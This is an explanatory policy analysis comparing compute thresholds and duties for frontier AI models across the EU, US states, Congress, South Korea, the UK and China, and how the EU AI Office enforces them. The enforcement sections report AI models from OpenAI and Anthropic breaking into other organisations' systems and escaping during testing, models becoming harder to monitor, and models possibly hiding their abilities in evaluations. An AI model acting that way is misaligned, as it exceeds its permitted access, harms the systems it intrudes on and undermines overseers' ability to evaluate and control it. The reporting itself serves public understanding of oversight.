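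The delay has probably done less harm than the Commission's critics feared. If the Commission had adopted the 10^26 recommendation in 2025, it would have removed the automatic duty to notify for several models that later advanced the frontier. The lack of progress on other triggers is more harmful, because they are most needed for capable models below 10^25. Only a drastic cut to the compute threshold would cover those models.

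## How do other jurisdictions draw the line?

Governments outside the EU that use training compute to select models for stricter rules have mostly chosen a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The figure comes from a US executive order that was in force for less than fifteen months.

### The American order and what replaced it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to say how they protected the training run and the weights, and what their adversarial tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The reporting rule did not require developers to tell downstream companies anything.

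President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration replaced many of Biden's AI policies with ones meant to speed up development, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (2025). In an order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before broader release. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) notes that this is voluntary. The accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

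Even without a compute threshold, the federal government can still act against a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But without a published threshold, a developer can't work out in advance which models might prompt such an intervention.

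### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature tried first with SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

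A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It uses the same compute threshold, so his objection about small models still applies, but its requirements for developers are much lighter. They mainly have to disclose what they do about risks, and they can decide for themselves how much care is enough.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures its model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1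 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the compute threshold with a minimum computing cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition of a frontier model. They also adopted the $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

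The two laws differ. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, as CSIS notes. The state's financial regulator will also have broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York's requirements may diverge from California's again.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main addition in its law is a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply. The earliest date for these audits is 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

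### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) says the science ministry classifies systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI". Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. But compute may not be the only test, because a draft safety notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* combined this threshold with a second criterion. Under the draft, operators would also submit the results of their safety measures.

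Like the EU, South Korea regulates sensitive uses separately. A system that is both "high-performance" and "high-impact" must meet both sets of requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Operators of high-impact AI must arrange human oversight, plan how to protect users and document what they have done.

The Korean law doesn't divide duties between models and systems as clearly as the AI Act does. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that the text gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain each requirement binds, and that the decree and ministry guidelines came only later. None of the duties above requires every maker of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to the companies that build on it.

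### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom chose not to follow the EU with a general AI law. Under a 2023 policy paper, existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields, and the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. In February 2024 the government suggested that future rules might use training compute and capability tests together to determine which models they cover, but it did not propose a compute threshold. The Labour government elected that July promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

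China regulates generative AI mainly according to whether a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures of August 2023 contain no compute threshold. They apply to companies that provide generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API, and exempt those that develop the technology without offering it to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. A small model in a popular chatbot can therefore face stricter rules than a very large one that a company uses only internally.

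China's rules also treat the supply chain differently. The Interim Measures require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources. In a technical document published in February 2024, the national standards committee tells companies that build on someone else's model to choose one registered with the authorities. These companies therefore have to check the model's official status, but that duty doesn't entitle them to learn its weaknesses.

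### The bills before Congress

Most of the bills in Congress that name a compute figure also use 10^26. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
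|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published risk framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuous assessment by a government-licensed organisation |

A new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This restriction is odd because the bill tells the official to take better training methods into account, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could use about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP two years earlier, and the official would have no power to bring the new model under the rules.

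Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to government testing before release. The definition of the models covered could be broadened or narrowed, but not easily. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the energy secretary could propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that Senate leaders had discussed another bill for models with "the most advanced capabilities", though the details were still under negotiation.

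The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June uses the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its rules would apply to a developer that trains a model above that threshold and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. In the autumn it circulated a draft bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), turns the framework's ideas into legislation.

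### Which state laws would these bills override?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, and says that states could still regulate how people use AI.

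The bill seems to restrict state laws on more models than it would itself regulate. Its federal duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its clause on state laws refers to disclosures about "an AI model", with no minimum size. A state might therefore be unable to require safety reports on models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though federal law wouldn't require them either.

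The bill grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which goes further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would impose a three-year block, renewable by Congress, on state laws about how developers build models. The block would cover California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in its June framework that Congress should do this only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Critics replied that the draft did not meet that standard. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes one who thought it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act with something weaker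 than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended common national rules on disclosure but promised to revise the override clause. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and Democrats will control both houses of the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws less strict than itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Such a law would set a national minimum and let states choose a lower compute threshold,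 as long as their rules counted as stricter.

### What is covered in one place and not in another

The table compares the main rules and proposals. For laws with several tiers, it gives the compute threshold first.

| Rule | Trigger | Who is bound | Main duties | Information for downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model; stricter duties above 10^25 | Model providers | Documentation; in the stricter tier, also testing, risk reduction and security | Yes, except for some open-source models |
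| US order of 2023, revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Companies training such models | Reports to the government | No |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers | Public reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | Only what developers publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California's | Developers | Similar, with faster incident reports | Only what developers publish |
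| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | 10^26, possibly with a second criterion | Operators of AI systems | Risk management and user protection | No general duty |
| United Kingdom | No compute figure | Nobody specifically as a model developer | Voluntary testing | No general duty |
| China's Interim Measures, in force | Generative AI offered to the public | Service providers | Lawful data and models; assessment and registration of influential services | No general duty |
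| FRONTIER Act, a bill | 10^26; more duties with higher revenue and spending | Developers | Public reports, incident reports, audits | Only what developers publish |
| Anthropic's framework, a proposal | 10^25, plus high revenue or spending | Developers | Testing, outside evaluation, public reports | Only what developers publish |

The differences between jurisdictions' rules matter most in practice for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because most of the large models on Epoch AI's list fall in that range. Four hypothetical models illustrate these differences.

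| Model | EU | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, large company | Lower tier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General-purpose, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, large company | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| General-purpose, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, start-up with $20 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending | Upper tier | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
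| Virus genomes only, 5 × 10^23 FLOP, large company | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up's model is the largest of the four, but Anthropic's framework would leave it out because the company earns and spends too little. If the start-up raised more money and spent $3 billion a year, the framework would cover it. The FRONTIER Act would still apply only its basic duties, because it counts a developer as large only if it exceeds the minimum for both revenue and spending. Of these rules, only the American order of 2023 would have required a report on the virus model.

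The threshold applies to each of a developer's models separately. If a company trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a better one with 6 × 10^25, California would require a report on the first but not the second. The American texts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total but don't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, much of which the EU counts. A model could therefore exceed 10^26 FLOP by the EU's method but not by California's.

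These differences matter less for a company that sells worldwide. If a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe, EU rules require the developer to test the model and protect its weights, which also benefits customers elsewhere. But the developer's full safety report goes to the AI Office, so California's officials don't automatically see it.

### What companies that build on a model can learn

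A firm in Chicago builds a hiring tool similar to the Munich firm's and sells it only in the United States. If the underlying model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, none of the state frontier laws requires its developer to publish anything about it. California's AB 2013 may help a little, because it requires developers to summarise their training data however much compute they used. For anything else, the firm depends on what the developer volunteers, its contract and its own tests.

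California's SB 53 requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish the model's intended uses, restrictions, output types and supported languages. This is more useful in one respect than the form in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't tell downstream companies which languages the training data contained. But a model can officially support Polish and still read Polish CVs badly, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to say how well the model performs.

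The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same list. Trahan's summary says the public report would cover a model's capabilities, but the bill lists no general account of capabilities or limitations, only assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The bill forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" about anything the report must cover. A developer might break that rule by listing Polish as supported while knowing that the model could barely read it. But only government lawyers could seek the penalties, and the bill gives the Chicago firm no right to an answer within a set time.

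Anthropic's framework comes closer to the EU's wording. It would require developers to publish a document summarising a model's "capabilities and limitations" and its test results. They would have to do this only when they released a model with greater dangerous capabilities or weaker safeguards than before, so a cheaper model with no new dangers might come without the document.

American legislators have required developers to inform other businesses directly, but the duty depends on what a system is used for. In its original form, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations using them about known limitations, training data and tests for discrimination. The Chicago firm's customers would need this kind of information about the hiring tool. The Act would not have given the firm a general right to the same information from the maker of the model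 inside the tool, which Article 53 provides in the EU.

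## How are the duties enforced, and what has enforcement shown?

The AI company in the hiring example risks little by ignoring Article 53 unless somebody checks whether it complies. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It acts through the AI Office and has had formal enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

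### From a question to a recall

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The information received isn't enough, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
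| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq notes that the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation.

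Article 93 gives the Commission different powers over the two tiers of duties. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. That clause omits Article 55, which contains the upper tier's main duties. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find cause for "serious and substantiated concern". It can therefore order a company to write missing documentation without testing anything, but it needs people who can test advanced models before it can order better safeguards. The text doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is much harsher.

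The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could see what the testers asked and train the model to do well on it.

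Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If there is a risk of serious damage, it can act sooner and keep a model off the market based on an apparent breach. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must also hear that provider before closing them.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. Such an order could also hurt the business's customers more than a fine would. If the Commission withdrew the AI company's model, the Munich firm would lose the model its hiring tool is built on without having broken any rule.

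### What signing the Code changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed.

Signing the Code gives a company a ready way to show that it complies, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But a company that doesn't sign may gain less freedom than it hoped. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, has seen how the AI Office deals with them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the alternative to signing as "complying with its three chapters another way". If the AI Office takes the same view, it will judge companies by the Code whether or not they sign it.

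xAI's partial signature matters to firms that build on its models, because the promise to answer their further questions within 14 days is in the transparency chapter.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the safety chapter, but that didn't stop their models from breaking into other organisations' systems during tests, as the companies disclosed in July 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking by a model from Meta, which refused to sign. There are too few cases to tell whether signatories are any safer.

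### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right because Borak and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* both reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend.

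The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety advice from outsiders. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. She said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

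In the other set, more than 30 companies were asked how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv reports that these companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. Mondaq reports that they had done neither. If Euractiv is right, some may have published a summary, so the figure doesn't prove that they all broke the law. Some may also sell only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the duty to publish had applied for a year, and informal contact had evidently not gotten answers from every provider.

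Mätzler's account suggests that the two sets overlapped, since providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He also infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. None of these accounts mentions providers being asked whether they had passed the documentation on to companies like the Munich firm.

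That may reflect what is easy to see from outside. Anyone can notice a missing training summary, because providers must publish it. The documentation for downstream companies is private, so the AI Office learns that documentation is missing or poor only if it asks or a customer complains. The office could find out through an ordinary request under Article 91, and it could compare what several providers send their customers with what they tell the authorities.

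### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some evidence for the AI Office's preference for informal talks, which the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* page calls its "first tool of choice".

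Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office went beyond talks in this case and sent both companies formal requests, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By November the Commission had asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

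Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The companies can point to the exclusion for models used only for research before release. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested getting round it by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen similarly says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

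The exclusion for models used only for research before release is a weaker defence for some models than for others. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, points out that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI can hardly claim the exclusion for it. The other model existed only inside the company, so the Commission would have to rely on its broader reading of the law.

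Timing could cause a separate dispute. The incidents came to light in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company could argue that it can't be fined for something it did before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weak risk assessment or security had continued after that date.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a corrective order or a fine against any model provider. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. The replies are confidential, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the companies broke the law or whether the August requests led any provider to improve its security or documentation.

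### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July 2026, close to the 38 Soares reported for the AI safety team. Another 34 people handle regulation and compliance. If all 72 (38 plus 34) had worked only on the August requests, there would have been about two people per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

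Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral. The number of staff probably matters less than their expertise and resources. A few specialists can read a company's security plan, but finding out whether a model hides its abilities during a test takes computing power, secure facilities and people who have done such work before.

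The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

The Commission can also hire outside experts, but the rules on independence could make them hard to find. When choosing an evaluator, the Commission must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months, although the regulation doesn't ban everyone who has had one. The Code pushes providers to hire independent testers for their own assessments, so the most experienced organisations are likely to have worked for the companies that the Commission wants to examine.

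The scientific panel, another source of expertise, has 60 independent members who can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. An alert doesn't bind the Commission, but it can prompt an evaluation or a designation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, if it gives good reasons, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call. These powers could make the panel especially useful for capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which providers don't have to report. But members need evidence to raise an alert, and they may have none about a model that a company uses only internally.

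Nobody can say whether the Commission has the capacity to evaluate a leading model until it has evaluated one. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain, The Future Society and others point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including figures for training compute.

### Pressure to act and pressure to wait

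Most of the leading developers are American, so enforcement is also a matter of foreign policy. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The civil-society groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers still wanted it to start early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

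The Commission has some reason for caution, because the law on research models is unsettled and a first fine that the EU's courts annulled would encourage other providers to resist. It could reduce that risk by starting with providers that have published no training summary, since it is easy to prove that a document is missing. Such a case would show that breaking the rules has consequences, but it would not address the dangers that made the summer's incidents alarming.

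Waiting also has a drawback, because providers will learn from the AI Office's first decisions how lenient their own risk tiers and security goals can be. Four months after gaining its powers, the office has shown that it will ask questions, but a large company can answer them easily.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, though it might not decide until January. The proceedings could end without a fine. But if the Commission ruled against either company, it would have to explain why the Act applies to models that escaped during testing, and the company could challenge that explanation in court.
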